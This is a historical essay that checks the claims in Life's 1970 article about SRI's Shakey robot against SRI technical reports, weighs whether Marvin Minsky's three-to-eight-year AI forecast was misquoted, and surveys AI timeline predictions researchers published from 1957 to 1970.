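`shut(W, go(A, B, S0))`

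This expression is the plan, read from the inside out: begin in S0, go from A to B, then shut the window. The answer to the ramp problem has the same form with more layers. In simplified notation, it would be something like this:

`pushoff(box, climb(ramp, pushto(platform, ramp, goto(ramp, S0))))`

The method was elegant, but the program needed a rule for everything that an action leaves unchanged, and the number of possible lines of proof grew very quickly. Raphael wrote that this bookkeeping eventually led the group to stop using the method for robot problems and write STRIPS, whose add and delete lists made those extra rules unnecessary.

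The robot still had to move. Nilsson (1970), in *Research on Intelligent Automata*, described the routines as they stood in early 1969. To push an object, the computer took these steps:

1. It calculated a starting point behind the object, using the object's position and size and the place where it should end up.
2. It planned a route to that point and drove the robot there.
3. It turned the robot to face the direction of the push.
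4. It rolled the robot forward until the bump detectors touched the object and stopped the motors.
5. It overrode the automatic stop and ran the motors for the number of steps that should take the object to its destination. Each step moved the robot 1/32 of an inch.

Nothing checked the result of the last step. If a wheel slipped, the computer still counted the right number of steps, but the ramp ended up in the wrong place. Raphael wrote that the first version could not check its progress through a plan, so a long plan had "virtually no chance of being successful", even if the plan was correct.

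This makes it very hard to believe that Shakey noticed the crooked ramp and straightened it. The 1969 programs did not look at the ramp again after pushing it. It would also have been difficult to detect the misalignment with the robot's sensors. Rosen put the range finder's accuracy at about ten percent, or an error of about seven inches at six feet, and the smallest square on the computer's map of the room was about a foot across. The story could have been an innocent mistake. An operator could start a push directly from the keyboard, and a visitor who saw a second push started this way might easily have thought that the robot had corrected itself.

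Shakey also could not have kept up with a platform that somebody was moving. If the first version bumped into something its camera had missed while travelling, it backed up, took another picture and planned a new route. It had no such safeguard when pushing objects. In February 1972 Raphael still listed surroundings that change without the robot's knowledge as something the group planned to study "very soon". The SRI scientist who told Darrach about being "hunted by an intelligent machine" was describing something Shakey could not yet do.

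### Corridors, baseboards and open doors

SRI's engineers called Shakey's surroundings "real, but contrived", and they designed them to suit the robot's camera and range finder. They first painted the blocks black so that the edges would stand out on camera, but the range finder depended on reflected light and black surfaces returned too little. Red worked for both instruments because it looked dark to the camera but reflected enough light for the range finder. The engineers also used gray and white paint, left the blocks unmarked, and chose floor tiles with no pattern that the camera could detect. Evenly spaced ceiling lights and pale walls and floors removed nearly all shadows, and a strip of dark molding marked the bottom of the walls. The vision programs had no good way of dealing with the shadows, patterns and clutter of an ordinary office.

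In the first version, the computer's map covered one room. According to the reports that SRI reprinted, the group designed a new kind of map for the second version because it wanted to add several rooms and the hallways between them. One of those reports, written after the group had begun planning the second version, lists the routines for going through a doorway and traveling from room to room as not yet written. The half-dozen connected rooms in later descriptions of Shakey belong to the second version, which the group finished in 1971.

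Shakey may still have entered corridors. Its radio link let it travel some distance from the computer room, and the group took pictures of corridors with doors, signs and many other things in them. But Richard Duda, who worked on the vision programs, reported that the only complete program for interpreting a picture handled boxes and wedges in a simple room. He had not yet finished one for corridors. SRI's reprint gives no date for his note, but its figures have the same project number as Rosen's paper, which dates it to around 1970.

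The scientist's remark that Shakey "guides himself by watching the baseboards" is partly right. Duda described a program that aimed the camera at a corner or doorway, took a picture, traced the line of the baseboard and calculated where the robot was. The result was accurate to between 5 and 10 percent of the distance to the landmark. But the program corrected the robot's estimate of its position between movements and did not steer it along a wall. According to Nilsson, the first version used its camera only at the start of a journey and after an unexpected bump. In the second version, the software took pictures only after the robot had stopped rolling. While moving, Shakey tracked its position by counting motor steps.

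The search of the offices is even less likely to have happened. In 1972, Raphael gave an example of an order that was still awkward for the system: "go down the hall and take a picture through every open doorway". Darrach claimed to have watched Shakey do almost exactly this in 1970. The order was awkward because no single condition could express it as a goal for STRIPS, whose plans were fixed sequences of actions. Looking through each door in turn requires a loop, which repeats an action until the program finds what it wants or runs out of doors. A programmer could have written a special routine, and Raphael acknowledged that "awkward and unsatisfying coding tricks" could get around the problem. But he presented the problem to an audience in Tokyo as work for the next few years, which would be strange if the robot had already done the task for a reporter.

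Darrach's claim that the head made a slow full turn before the robot set off is more plausible. The programs of early 1969 did not use the motor that turned the head from side to side, but the first version's head could turn 180 degrees each way, so it could have made a full circle by going from one stop to the other. The second version's head could turn only 116 degrees to the left and 107 to the right, which is too little for a full turn.

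### Four miles an hour

Darrach gave Shakey's speed as about four miles an hour, a brisk walking pace, and wrote that he and the scientist hurried to keep up. SRI's programmers wrote that the robot "moves very slowly", so slowly that they designed the software to let a user do other things while the robot was moving.

The hardware points the same way. Four miles an hour is 70.4 inches a second, and at 1/32 of an inch per step the motors would have had to make about 2,250 steps a second while carrying a vehicle designed to weigh up to about 200 pounds. The touch sensors are better evidence. The engineers chose them to detect an obstacle within the robot's braking distance at top speed. The sensors were springs about six inches long, though the engineers could add piano wire for more reach. To stop within six inches from four miles an hour, Shakey would have had to brake like this:

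v² / 2d = (5.87 feet per second)² / (2 × 0.5 feet) ≈ 34 feet per second per second

This is slightly more than the acceleration of gravity, and more than most cars can manage in an emergency stop. A tall electronics rack with a camera on top would probably have fallen over. Even with sensors twice as long, the robot would have needed half that deceleration. A gentle stop, at a tenth of the acceleration of gravity, would allow a top speed of about 1.2 miles an hour with the six-inch springs. That is only an estimate from the design, and the robot may have been slower.

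Feigenbaum, in Kuipers and colleagues, guessed that Shakey probably never traveled a kilometer in total. At Life's figure of four miles an hour, it would have covered that distance in about nine minutes and 20 seconds. He was guessing more than 40 years later, but even if his figure was ten times too low, Shakey could have done all its traveling at that speed in little more than an hour and a half.

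Shakey spent most of a run computing rather than moving. In a caption to an SRI photograph in his book *Robot* (1998), the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that "on a very good day" Shakey could make and carry out a plan "over a period of hours". Moravec was not on the project, but his description agrees with Rosen's admission that even simple tasks still took "an inordinate amount of computation". Darrach didn't say how long the whole errand took, but if it took ten minutes at the pace he described, a two-hour run would have been 12 times as long.

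The five-second pause in front of the platform may well have happened, but it probably wasn't when the computer planned to use the ramp, because the computer normally finished its plan before the robot started to move. Five seconds would also have been very quick for making a new plan on the old computer, which several researchers were using at once and which Raphael called "just barely large enough for the simplest problems". Other things could make the robot stand still. The range finder had to warm up before each reading, and in the original design the robot rocked on its rubber wheels for about two seconds after a movement, too much for the camera to take a usable picture. The engineers later stiffened the wheels to reduce the rocking.

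### Which Shakey Darrach could have seen

Darrach did not date his visit, and the laboratory changed computers that year. Rosen's July paper reports work done on the old SDS 940 and says that the PDP-10 "is now being installed". If Darrach came in the first half of 1970, he saw the complete first version of the robot, which had a one-room map and tended to fail at the ramp. If he came later, the new computer was there or on its way, but the new software was unfinished. Raphael described the second version as only just completed in February 1972. Either way, SRI could not have shown him a robot that searched a row of offices and corrected its own mistakes with the ramp, unless people were helping it.

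The article's figure for the computer's memory fits the PDP-10, while the old machine had 64,000 words of 24 bits each, or about 1.5 million bits. The figure does not establish the date, because whoever told Darrach or a Life fact-checker about the new computer could have done so before it controlled the robot. The PDP-10 probably controlled the robot for simple journeys before the end of the year, since the caption about the maze, probably from National Geographic's November issue, names a PDP-10.

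Raphael also mentions a film of the first version, *Shakey: A First Generation Robot*. The film in the archives shows the later system, so SRI made at least two. If the first was ready in 1970, Darrach could have watched the robot on a screen, and a film that left out the hours of computing would explain some of his mistakes about speed. This is a guess. Raphael gives no date for the film, and the typical tasks he lists for the first version are going to a position and pushing three objects together, not the ramp.

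### The moon, familiar faces and steps

Darrach's claim about the moon closely resembles a passage in Rosen's paper. Rosen imagined a remote machine that could carry out orders such as exploring everything within a mile of its craft or building a bridge across "crevice #5". Darrach described Shakey laying planks across crevices. Rosen immediately added that the state of the art "will not support the above capability". He thought people would have to do such jobs by teleoperation for the time being, controlling the machine's movements from a distance, and could later hand over small parts of a job one at a time. NASA was paying for some of the research, which helps explain why space exploration came up in conversation at SRI. Darrach may have heard Rosen's example and missed or dropped the qualification.

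The laboratory's optimism was real, though. In the same paper, Rosen wrote that there seemed to be "no insuperable difficulties" in making the tasks complex enough for practical use, but he gave no date.

Nothing in the reports supports the claim that Shakey could learn to recognize a familiar face with "a few equations". The first version identified objects with a short series of tests that worked only because there were so few possibilities. It could tell a rectangular object from a triangular one, for example, by looking for pairs of parallel lines. Duda's more ambitious list had 14 kinds of region, including floors, doorknobs, thermostats and the faces of blocks, but not human faces. The camera's picture had at most 240 points on each side. The group had also decided at the start of the project not to do extensive research on visual pattern recognition, because it expected existing methods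 to be good enough.

Darrach's claim that Shakey was learning to think by analogy, such as from ramps to steps, is better founded, but it came too early. In 1970 the robot's learning consisted mostly of adding objects to its map. By February 1972, SRI had "recently" changed STRIPS so that it could save plans in a general form. A plan for getting from room A to room B became a plan for getting from any room to the one next door, and the planner could reuse parts of a long plan in a new one. In one of SRI's worked examples, Shakey blocks a door with a box, and the planner later reuses four steps of that plan to clear a different door. This learning was useful, but it replaced the names in a plan and kept the actions the same. To get from ramps to steps, a program would have to recognize that two different objects serve the same purpose, and the saved plans did not make that possible.

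Darrach was usually right about what Shakey was made of but much less reliable about what it could do. As he reported, the robot had six motors, two for the wheels and four for the camera's pan, tilt, focus and iris. A visitor can count motors, but he has to judge what a program will do next from what people tell him or from how the robot moves. Darrach also made some small errors. He got Shakey's and Turing's names wrong, although his date for Turing's proof, 33 years earlier, was about right. He wrote that Shakey lacked only taste and hearing, but it also lacked smell.

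### The verdicts

These verdicts apply to Shakey as it was in 1970.

| Claim in the Life article | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shakey could use a ramp to push a block off a platform | Accurate | Photographs from 1969 and Rosen's paper, though it often failed |
| It did so while Darrach watched | Undetermined | Raphael denied it, and the technical reports do not cover visits |
| It rolled at about four miles an hour | False, almost certainly | SRI's programmers called it very slow; braking would have been nearly impossible |
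| It steered by watching the baseboards | Exaggerated | Baseboards helped correct its position between movements |
| It searched the offices along a corridor | False, almost certainly | Still an awkward problem for the planner in 1972 |
| It thought for five seconds and found the answer | Undetermined | A pause is plausible, but probably had another cause |
| It noticed the crooked ramp and straightened it | False, unless an operator helped | The first version did not check its pushes |
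| It would follow a platform that somebody moved | False | SRI had worked only with static surroundings |
| Its computer held more than 7 million bits | Accurate | Matches the PDP-10, then being installed |
| It understood about 100 words of English | Undetermined | Rosen and Raphael confirm a small subset but give no number |
| A few equations would let it recognize a face | False | Its vision programs handled simple blocks |
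| It was learning to think by analogy | Exaggerated | General plans came later and did not compare different objects |
| It could work alone on the moon for months with the right devices | False | Rosen put such tasks beyond the state of the art |

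## What the researchers said about the article, and whether Minsky was misquoted

SRI's technical reports show what Shakey could do in 1970, but they do not cover Darrach's visits or his conversation with Minsky. The only evidence for those is what people said afterwards, and there isn't much of it. Muehlhauser collected most of it from three books: Pamela McCorduck's *Machines Who Think*, a history of AI first published in 1979; Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of the field; and *HAL's Legacy* (1997), a collection edited by David Stork that includes an interview with Minsky. Hart added a remark at the 2015 conference panel on Shakey.

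| Who | Where | Time after the article | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky | A written rebuttal, now missing | Probably a few weeks | Darrach attributed quotations to him that he denied |
| Raphael | McCorduck's *Machines Who Think* | Probably nine years or less | SRI demonstrated nothing; many quotations were imaginary or out of context |
| Minsky | Interview in *HAL's Legacy* | 26 or 27 years | The forecast was "made up" |
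| Hart | Conference panel, printed in 2017 | 44 years | Darrach got overexcited |

### Raphael on the visit to SRI

Raphael, who according to McCorduck had spent a lot of time with Darrach, gave the most detailed account. He told her that Darrach had completely fooled the group by seeming sincere and interested in the work. Darrach then wrote about Shakey hurrying from office to office, although the group was changing computer systems throughout his visits and "never demonstrated anything for him". Raphael also complained that many direct quotations "were imaginary or completely out of context".

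Muehlhauser quotes this from the 2004 edition of McCorduck's book. If the passage was already in the first edition, as it probably was, Raphael was speaking no more than nine years after the event, soon enough to remember whether a reporter from a national magazine saw the robot run. His explanation also fits the laboratory's records, which show that it changed computers in 1970. And he had no obvious reason to invent his admission that the group had been naive.

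Still, Darrach could have seen Shakey move. His guide was a young scientist whom he didn't name, and somebody could have started the robot for him on a day when Raphael was elsewhere. But he could not have seen the whole errand he described, because the robot of 1970 could not have done most of it.

SRI did let Life's people near Shakey, since the magazine printed photographs of Rosen with the robot and of another scientist facing it in an office. These don't contradict Raphael, because the robot could have been switched off when they were taken. Hart recalled that the group welcomed almost anybody, including a school party, a general who asked whether they could mount a 36-inch blade on the robot, and a government auditor who wanted to know whether the "packets of bits" SRI had received showed any tarnish. If such a welcoming group gave Darrach no demonstration, the most likely reason is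 that nothing was working.

A recollection by Bill Gates suggests that Darrach may have learned about the ramp from an SRI film. Feigenbaum, in Kuipers and colleagues, says that Gates turned up at the laboratory unannounced in 1971, when he was in high school. Feigenbaum quotes an email in which Gates wrote that a Shakey video from SRI had inspired him, and that the robot "decided to move things around so it could go up a ramp". If Gates saw the video before his visit, SRI had a film by 1971 that may have included the ramp, and Darrach could have watched it a year earlier. But Gates was writing decades later, and he may have been thinking of the film that SRI finished in 1972.

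Raphael is a much weaker witness on the Minsky quotation than on those from SRI. Darrach named none of the SRI people he quoted directly, including the scientist who joked in a photograph caption about building a female Shaky, but Raphael could have asked his colleagues whether they had said what Life printed. He could only have known about Darrach's conversation with Minsky from what Minsky told him.

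Raphael complained of both imaginary quotations and real ones taken out of context, but he didn't say which of Darrach's quotations were which.

### Minsky's denials, and a milder complaint from Hart

McCorduck wrote that Minsky was "so exercised" by the article that he wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations Darrach had attributed to him. Crevier wrote that Minsky "vehemently denied" the forecast when he saw it in print, and put out a letter denouncing the article. Muehlhauser dates the rebuttal to 1970, which would mean Minsky wrote it within six weeks of the article's publication.

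Neither historian's account, as Muehlhauser quotes it, includes any of the rebuttal's text. The two accounts may not be independent, because Crevier published 14 years after McCorduck and could have taken the story from her. McCorduck was also sympathetic to the researchers. In her memoir, *This Could Be Important* (2019), she calls Minsky and three others the founding fathers of AI and "American geniuses all of them", and she dedicated the book partly to Feigenbaum, as "dearest of friends". Her statement in *Machines Who Think* that the AI community felt victimized by "outright lies" may reflect that sympathy. But she was also in a good position to know that Minsky had been angry and had written something.

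In the 1997 interview, Minsky said that the forecast was "made up". He recalled that at the time he "believed in realism", and he summarized this view with a comment by John McCarthy, the founder of Stanford's AI laboratory, that if researchers worked really hard, they would have an intelligent system "in from four to four hundred years".

Muehlhauser couldn't trace that comment back to 1970. The earliest source he found for Minsky using it is a 1981 article. In 1977 McCarthy told a reporter that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, or "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", with the Einsteins first, and that he believed it would take "five to 500 years". A 1978 article has him giving the same range for domestic robots. So the joke was in circulation by the late 1970s, after several disappointing years for the field. Minsky was certainly cautious by then. In 1984 he told Fortune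 that the AI programs companies were so excited about relied largely on 20-year-old techniques. He may have been just as cautious in 1970, or he may have misremembered a later opinion as an earlier one, as people often do.

The joke isn't a very conservative forecast, because its range starts at four years, within the three to eight that Darrach printed. As a rough illustration, suppose each doubling of the time is equally likely, so that four to eight years has the same chance as 200 to 400. The chance of an intelligent system within eight years is then log(8/4) / log(400/4), or about 15 percent, and the median is 40 years. Minsky probably didn't mean the range to be used this way. But someone who held that view in 1970 could honestly have told a reporter that a machine might arrive in four years, and still have been furious to read that it would.

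Hart was much gentler than Raphael or Minsky. He wrote that Darrach "seemed to hyperventilate a bit", citing the subtitle about a machine with a mind of its own. He grouped Darrach with people who worried that machines would take over the world, and put the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that AI was impossible in principle, at the other extreme. Hart did not mention any invented scenes or quotations. This omission is only slight evidence in Darrach's favor, because Hart was speaking at a celebration of the robot, where a joke about an old magazine story would have been more fitting than a list of complaints.

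### The missing rebuttal

Minsky's rebuttal could probably settle the matter, but no copy has turned up. Muehlhauser was still looking for one in 2016. McCorduck called the rebuttal long, so it probably explains what Minsky claimed to have really said. If he wrote that he had given three to eight years for some lesser machine, or on some condition, then Darrach distorted a real remark. If he wrote that the subject never came up, then either Darrach invented the passage or Minsky was lying within weeks of the article's publication.

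It isn't clear who received the rebuttal. Crevier's account suggests that Minsky circulated it, though perhaps only among colleagues. Life had a letters page, where a complaint about the 20 November issue would probably have appeared in December, but no such letter has surfaced. This would be easy to check, since a dealer's page, *Life Magazine, December 11, 1970*, offers one of the likely issues for as little as $16.95. The SIGART Newsletter, the bulletin of the computing profession's special interest group on AI, was another natural place for a protest, but no item about the article has turned up there.

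Muehlhauser mentions no answer from Darrach or from Life. That silence is hard to interpret, because an editor without good notes of the interview might have let the complaint drop, but a busy editor might have ignored it even with notes that supported the quotation. Darrach lived until 1997, so historians had more than 25 years in which to ask him how he got the quotation. Muehlhauser does not mention McCorduck or Crevier doing so.

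### Did Minsky say it?

The best evidence against the quotation is how quickly Minsky denied it. He did so in late 1970, when nobody could yet have proved the forecast wrong because even its earliest deadline was three years away. His 1997 denial is much weaker evidence, because by then the forecast had been an embarrassment for nearly 20 years.

But Minsky had reasons to disown the article in 1970 even if it quoted him accurately. Darrach had printed his complaint about officials at the Pentagon, which paid for much of the research at Minsky's laboratory, and had reported that colleagues thought his timetable wishful. If Minsky had talked too freely to Darrach, he would have had good reason to be "exercised" when he saw the result.

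The forecast also fits badly with what Minsky himself published. In 1961 he wrote that machines might surpass people "within our lifetime", and in 1967 he expected the problem to be substantially solved "within a generation". Going from a generation to eight years at most would have been a big change of mind in three years, and Darrach reported no breakthrough that could explain it. But people say bolder things in conversation than in print, so the difference is only weak evidence that he was misquoted.

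Darrach's general reliability matters more. Muehlhauser doubts the quotation partly because of the article's factual errors. Getting Turing's first name wrong is carelessness, and a careless reporter is more likely to garble a quotation than to invent one. The account of the errand is far more damaging, because Darrach wrote that he saw it himself. If Raphael was right that SRI showed Darrach nothing, he was willing to describe a scene he had not witnessed, and readers have little reason to trust him when he writes that Minsky "told me" something.

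Even the errand, however, was based on the 1969 ramp experiment. Darrach seems to have started with something true and made it faster, smoother and more dramatic. If he treated the interview the same way, Minsky said something about machines reaching human intelligence soon, and Darrach made it more dramatic.

There is also some evidence that the quotation is genuine. Darrach wrote that he checked "Minsky's prophecy" with other people in AI. If he did, he had a forecast before he wrote the article. Making it up would also have been a big risk, because the field was so small that any of these people could have telephoned Minsky. But none of them has come forward to confirm or deny that Darrach asked, and if he invented the forecast, he could have invented the check as well.

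The quotation's content also sounds like a researcher's. Minsky was working on a mechanical hand and on getting a computer to understand nursery rhymes, and the machine in the quotation greases cars, reads Shakespeare and tells jokes. A film reviewer could have thought of those examples, but was less likely to think of a machine that educates itself to genius level in a few months. That idea must have come from somebody in the field. It needn't have been Minsky, since Darrach attributed a similar idea, about computers designing better computers, to "the men at Project MAC" in general.

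The grammar is also a small clue that Life may have quoted Minsky accurately. Life's quotation begins with the slightly odd phrase "In from three to eight years", and in the 1997 interview he used the same construction, "in from four to four hundred years". This could easily be a coincidence, or Minsky could have been echoing a quotation that had annoyed him for a quarter of a century.

Accounts from several people who heard Minsky speak suggest he might well have said something like this without meaning it as a forecast. The science journalist John Horgan interviewed him for a profile, part of which appears in *Why AI Pioneer Marvin Minsky Called Me "Racist"*. Horgan had the impression that Minsky made up his answers on the spot instead of recalling them, and never kept to one persona for long. At one point Minsky interrupted himself to mutter, "I'm rambling here". A reporter published by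 the Alicia Patterson Foundation heard him tell a lecture audience that people would come to understand intelligence, and then feel contempt for it, "in the next ten or a thousand years", a range that another reporter might have shortened to ten years.

Minsky also liked to hedge startling claims as he made them. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said that a large IBM computer of the day, given more memory, could be as intelligent as man "in fairly broad areas". He introduced this with "Although I doubt it", and without those words the quotation would have been sensational.

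The forecast is the only passage in the Life article where Minsky speaks about the future without a hedge. He qualifies his hopes and warnings elsewhere with "could", "may" or "might", but the forecast uses "will" five times and states no condition. Perhaps he said an "if" or a "could" that was left out of the printed quotation. But a person who was sure that intelligent machines were coming and unsure what they would do would also talk like this, so the pattern is only a hint that he was misquoted.

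Darrach may also have been working from old notes. He gave Minsky's age as 42, but Minsky had turned 43 on 9 August 1970. Unless the age was another slip, Darrach had at least some of his material more than three months before the article appeared. He didn't mention using a tape recorder. If he reconstructed the four-sentence quotation from notes, he could have got the subject and the numbers right but misstated how confident Minsky was.

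How these points add up depends on what is supposed to have happened:

- **Darrach invented the passage.** This fits Minsky's words in 1997 and Raphael's charge of imaginary quotations. It fits less well with Darrach's apparent habit of embellishing real events, and it requires him either to have taken a false forecast around a very small field or to have invented those conversations too.
- **Darrach distorted a real remark.** Minsky might have named three to eight years as the earliest possibility, or said it about a narrower machine, or been joking. This explains both the detail in the quotation and the anger of the denial. The weakness is that Minsky said "made up" in 1997 and not "out of context", though after so many years he may not have cared about the difference.
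- **Darrach quoted him accurately and Minsky regretted it.** Minsky was an optimist who liked to provoke, and he had reasons to be embarrassed. But he would have had to write a long and false denial within weeks, while at least one witness, Darrach, could contradict him.

The best guess is that Darrach distorted what Minsky said, though he may have invented the quotation or reported it accurately. The guess is based mostly on the two men's habits, since their conversation was private, and a copy of the rebuttal or of Darrach's notes could overturn it.

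### How the quotation spread

Minsky's denial has been in print since McCorduck's history and is also in Crevier's, so later writers could have found it without archival research, but many evidently didn't look. The quotation is a convenient example of AI researchers' overconfidence because it is short, comes from a famous scientist and turned out to be wildly wrong. The denial makes it a much weaker example, since the quotation is then evidence only of what a reporter wrote.

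The website AIWS.net repeats the forecast without the denial in a timeline entry, *This week in The History of AI*. According to the entry's heading, Life quoted Minsky, which is true, but a reader will naturally take it to mean that Minsky said it. The entry also drops the "from" in "In from three to eight years" and gives Darrach's subject as "Shakey the Dog". The article has a large photograph of Shakey, which looks nothing like a dog, so whoever wrote the entry had probably not seen the article.

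Even careful writers have changed the words. In Muehlhauser's version, the machine "will be able to educate itself with fantastic speed", whereas Life printed "will begin to educate itself". The difference is small, but it affects the forecast, because a machine that is able to educate itself might never start on the way to genius level. Muehlhauser gives the denials in full and was arguing against the quotation's reliability, so he had no motive to alter it. He presumably made a copying mistake, which anyone who copies from him will repeat.

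A copy of Wikiquote's page *Marvin Minsky* attributes the remark about pets to him, citing Life, directly after several quotations from his Turing Award lecture. He published that lecture himself, so there is no doubt about its wording, but the page presents both kinds of quotation in the same way. McCorduck and Crevier report that Minsky denied the forecast or "quotations" in general, but neither mentions the pets in the passages Muehlhauser quotes.

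Somebody else may have said it first. McCorduck credits the idea to Ed Fredkin, a computer scientist then at MIT, who expected that mature AIs would find people dull and might keep them as pets. She dates his remark to "more than forty years" before 2019, which could be before or after the Life article. Fredkin may have borrowed the joke from Minsky, or Minsky from Fredkin, or both may have been repeating a common joke at MIT. Darrach may also have heard it from Fredkin and attributed it to Minsky. The tone also differs, because the machines in McCorduck's version are bored, while those in Life have taken control and people survive only because the machines allow it.

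Darrach's line about the brain as a computer "made out of meat" has somewhat better support, since other writers also credit Minsky with calling the brain a "meat machine", though some of them may have got the idea from Life.

The title "first electronic person" has lasted better than anything else in the article. Stanford News repeated it in its obituary of Nilsson as a sign of the robot's celebrity. Nobody seems to have minded it much, although Raphael considered the article partly imaginary.

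### What a careful writer can attribute to Minsky

A writer can safely say that Darrach quoted Minsky in Life in November 1970 as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, and that Minsky denied saying it. The quotation and the denial belong in the same sentence, or at least the same paragraph. "Minsky predicted" is too strong. "Life fabricated a quotation" is also too strong, because the only direct evidence of fabrication is Minsky's own word.

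The same caution applies to Minsky's other quotations in the article, including the remarks about pets, meat and the Pentagon. Nobody has shown that he denied each of these separately, but they come from the same reporter, and Minsky's complaint was about more than one quotation. It would be inconsistent to reject the forecast because Darrach was unreliable but still use the line about pets.

The common reply from other researchers, "give us 15 years", calls for even more caution, because Darrach is the only source for it. If he exaggerated what Minsky told him, he may have exaggerated what they said too. The quote isn't independent evidence that AI researchers in 1970 expected human-level machines by 1985.

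Anyone who wants to show what Minsky believed should use his signed statements of 1961 and 1967, which are still very optimistic. A writer who wants to quote Life anyway, as an example of what the public was reading, should copy the quotation from the magazine.

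## Forecasts that researchers published under their own names, 1957 to 1970

In the 13 years before the Life article, several researchers, including Minsky, published forecasts under their own names. Nobody disputes the wording of these forecasts, so they are much better evidence of what AI researchers expected than anything Darrach reported.

### Simon's ten years and twenty years

Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) is the text of a talk that Simon gave on 14 November 1957 at an operations research conference in Pittsburgh. (Operations research applies mathematics to management problems such as scheduling a factory.) It includes four predictions, which Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints. Within ten years:

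1. A digital computer will be the world's chess champion, "unless the rules bar it ...".
2. A computer will discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem.
3. A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value.
4. Psychologists will express most of their theories as computer programs or as qualitative statements.

Only the first prediction is easy to check, because the others depend on which theorems count as important or which critics one asks. None of the four predicts a human-level machine. Simon made his claim about the whole range of human problems in the same talk, but he didn't give it the ten-year limit or any other date.

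Simon argued from programs that already existed. One had learned to tell the letter O from A, another found proofs in logic, and others designed small electric motors or composed music in the style of Palestrina. He warned his audience that successful examples were "still very few". In chess, he reported only that several computers knew "the rudiments". A chess expert quoted on the Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page says he laughed at the prediction because he had read about the authors' own chess program and "knew too much about chess".

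Richard Bellman, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, where Newell also worked, objected in a letter to the editor on "Heuristic Problem Solving" (1958). He offered forecasters a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. He was presumably being sarcastic. Events can disprove a prediction that something will never happen, but not one that it will happen someday. The joke is a little unfair to Simon, who had set a deadline. In their published reply (1958), Simon and Newell summed up Bellman's view of their predictions as "incorrect, irresponsible, and sensationalist".

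Simon never withdrew his four predictions. When the computer scientist William Rapaport asked him for the source of the one about chess, Simon replied in an email, *citation needed for your prediction about chess* (1998), that he considered the four "a highly successful exercise in futurology". He wrote that he would make them again for the same reasons, and added that some people never seem to learn.

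In 1960, Simon published his best-known forecast, that within 20 years machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do". RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates it to 1965, which moves the forecast's deadline from 1980 to 1985. This common mistake probably comes from a book in which Simon reprinted the forecast in 1965.

Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant a human-level machine, because the neighboring sentences are about comparative advantage, the principle that a firm should assign work by who is relatively better at it. Simon worked out the idea in another 1960 essay, which Langlois's *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (2002) quotes at length. If a computer is 1,000 times faster than a bookkeeper at arithmetic but only 100 times faster than a stenographer at taking dictation, the firm gets more from its computer by automating the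 bookkeeping, so it still hires stenographers. Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work such as driving earth-moving equipment, solving some kinds of unfamiliar problems and dealing with others face to face.

But comparative advantage only limits what employers will do with machines, and Simon's forecast was about what machines would be able to do. He marked the difference himself by starting one sentence with "Technologically" and the next with "Economically". In the essay that Langlois quotes, Simon expected the technical means of replacing "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. He wrote that it would be surprising if machines did not match the brain's problem-solving abilities "within the next decade", though he thought they would take much longer to match eyes, hands and legs. His forecasts of 1960 together put a machine that could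 reason like a person in 1970 and one that could do all human work in 1980. Also, once an hour of computing costs less than 100 hours of the stenographers' wages, the firm has a reason to replace them as well.

### Good's moving date

I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes, gave more dates than anyone else. He gave the first in a June 1959 lecture at IBM's research center, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*. He guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", that is, it would arrive between 1972 and 1989.

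This guess applied only if somebody built the machine within 100 years, which Good thought "odds on", meaning more likely than not. If he put the chance of success within the century at 60 percent and meant his range to cover the middle two-thirds of cases, then the chance of having the machine by 1989 was 5/6 of 60 percent, or 50 percent. That would make 1989 the date with even odds, ten years later than the 1979 that a quick reading suggests.

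In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good named a single year, 1978, and introduced it with "For what it is worth". He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. He thought that by then machines would be designing better machines and science would be developing explosively. He admitted that he might be wrong and that computers might prove "merely fantastically useful" for finding information, but he thought it more likely than not that they had no such limit.

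Good was already less confident when he finished *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which he drafted in 1963 and revised in May 1964. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and thought it more probable than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. He also wrote that what people and computers achieved together "by say 1980" would probably encourage large grants for further development. This implies that he no longer expected the machine in 1978, since researchers would still be seeking funding to develop it in 1980.

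*Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970) gave Good's forecast for an ultraintelligent machine as about 1994, plus or minus ten years, and proposed an association to deal with the dangers of such machines. His central date was 16 years later than in 1962, so the expected wait had grown by eight years. Part of the change could be due to the target, since an ultraintelligent machine is more than a useful artificial brain. But Good thought it "fairly probable" that ultraintelligence would cost only twice as much as ordinary human intelligence, so by his own reasoning the harder target should not have added many years.

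### Minsky's two forecasts and McCarthy's reported aim

Minsky gave no calendar dates in the forecasts he published under his own name. In 1961, when he was 33, he wrote that within our lifetime machines "may surpass us in general intelligence", and that he believed Simon and his colleagues agreed. If he meant his own lifetime, he could have expected to live perhaps 40 more years, though he lived another 55.

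The 1967 forecast is more confident and probably predicts an earlier date. Minsky wrote, "Within a generation, I am convinced, few compartments of intellect will remain outside the ...", and said the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast came due between 1992 and 1997. As evidence he listed programs that played games and learned to play them, handled abstract mathematical problems, and dealt with ordinary-language expressions. He called these "the beginnings". The words "few" and "substantially" leave room for exceptions, and the forecast covers only intellect, not physical skills such as greasing a car.

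The only evidence of McCarthy's view is a secondhand report. Moravec wrote in 1988 that McCarthy had started the AI project at Stanford in 1963 to build "a fully intelligent machine in a decade", a goal Moravec thought had been plausible at the time. Moravec was a schoolboy in 1963, but he later took his doctorate at Stanford and would have heard the stories people told there about the laboratory. The goal was also not necessarily a forecast, because a founder may aim for something he thinks unlikely.

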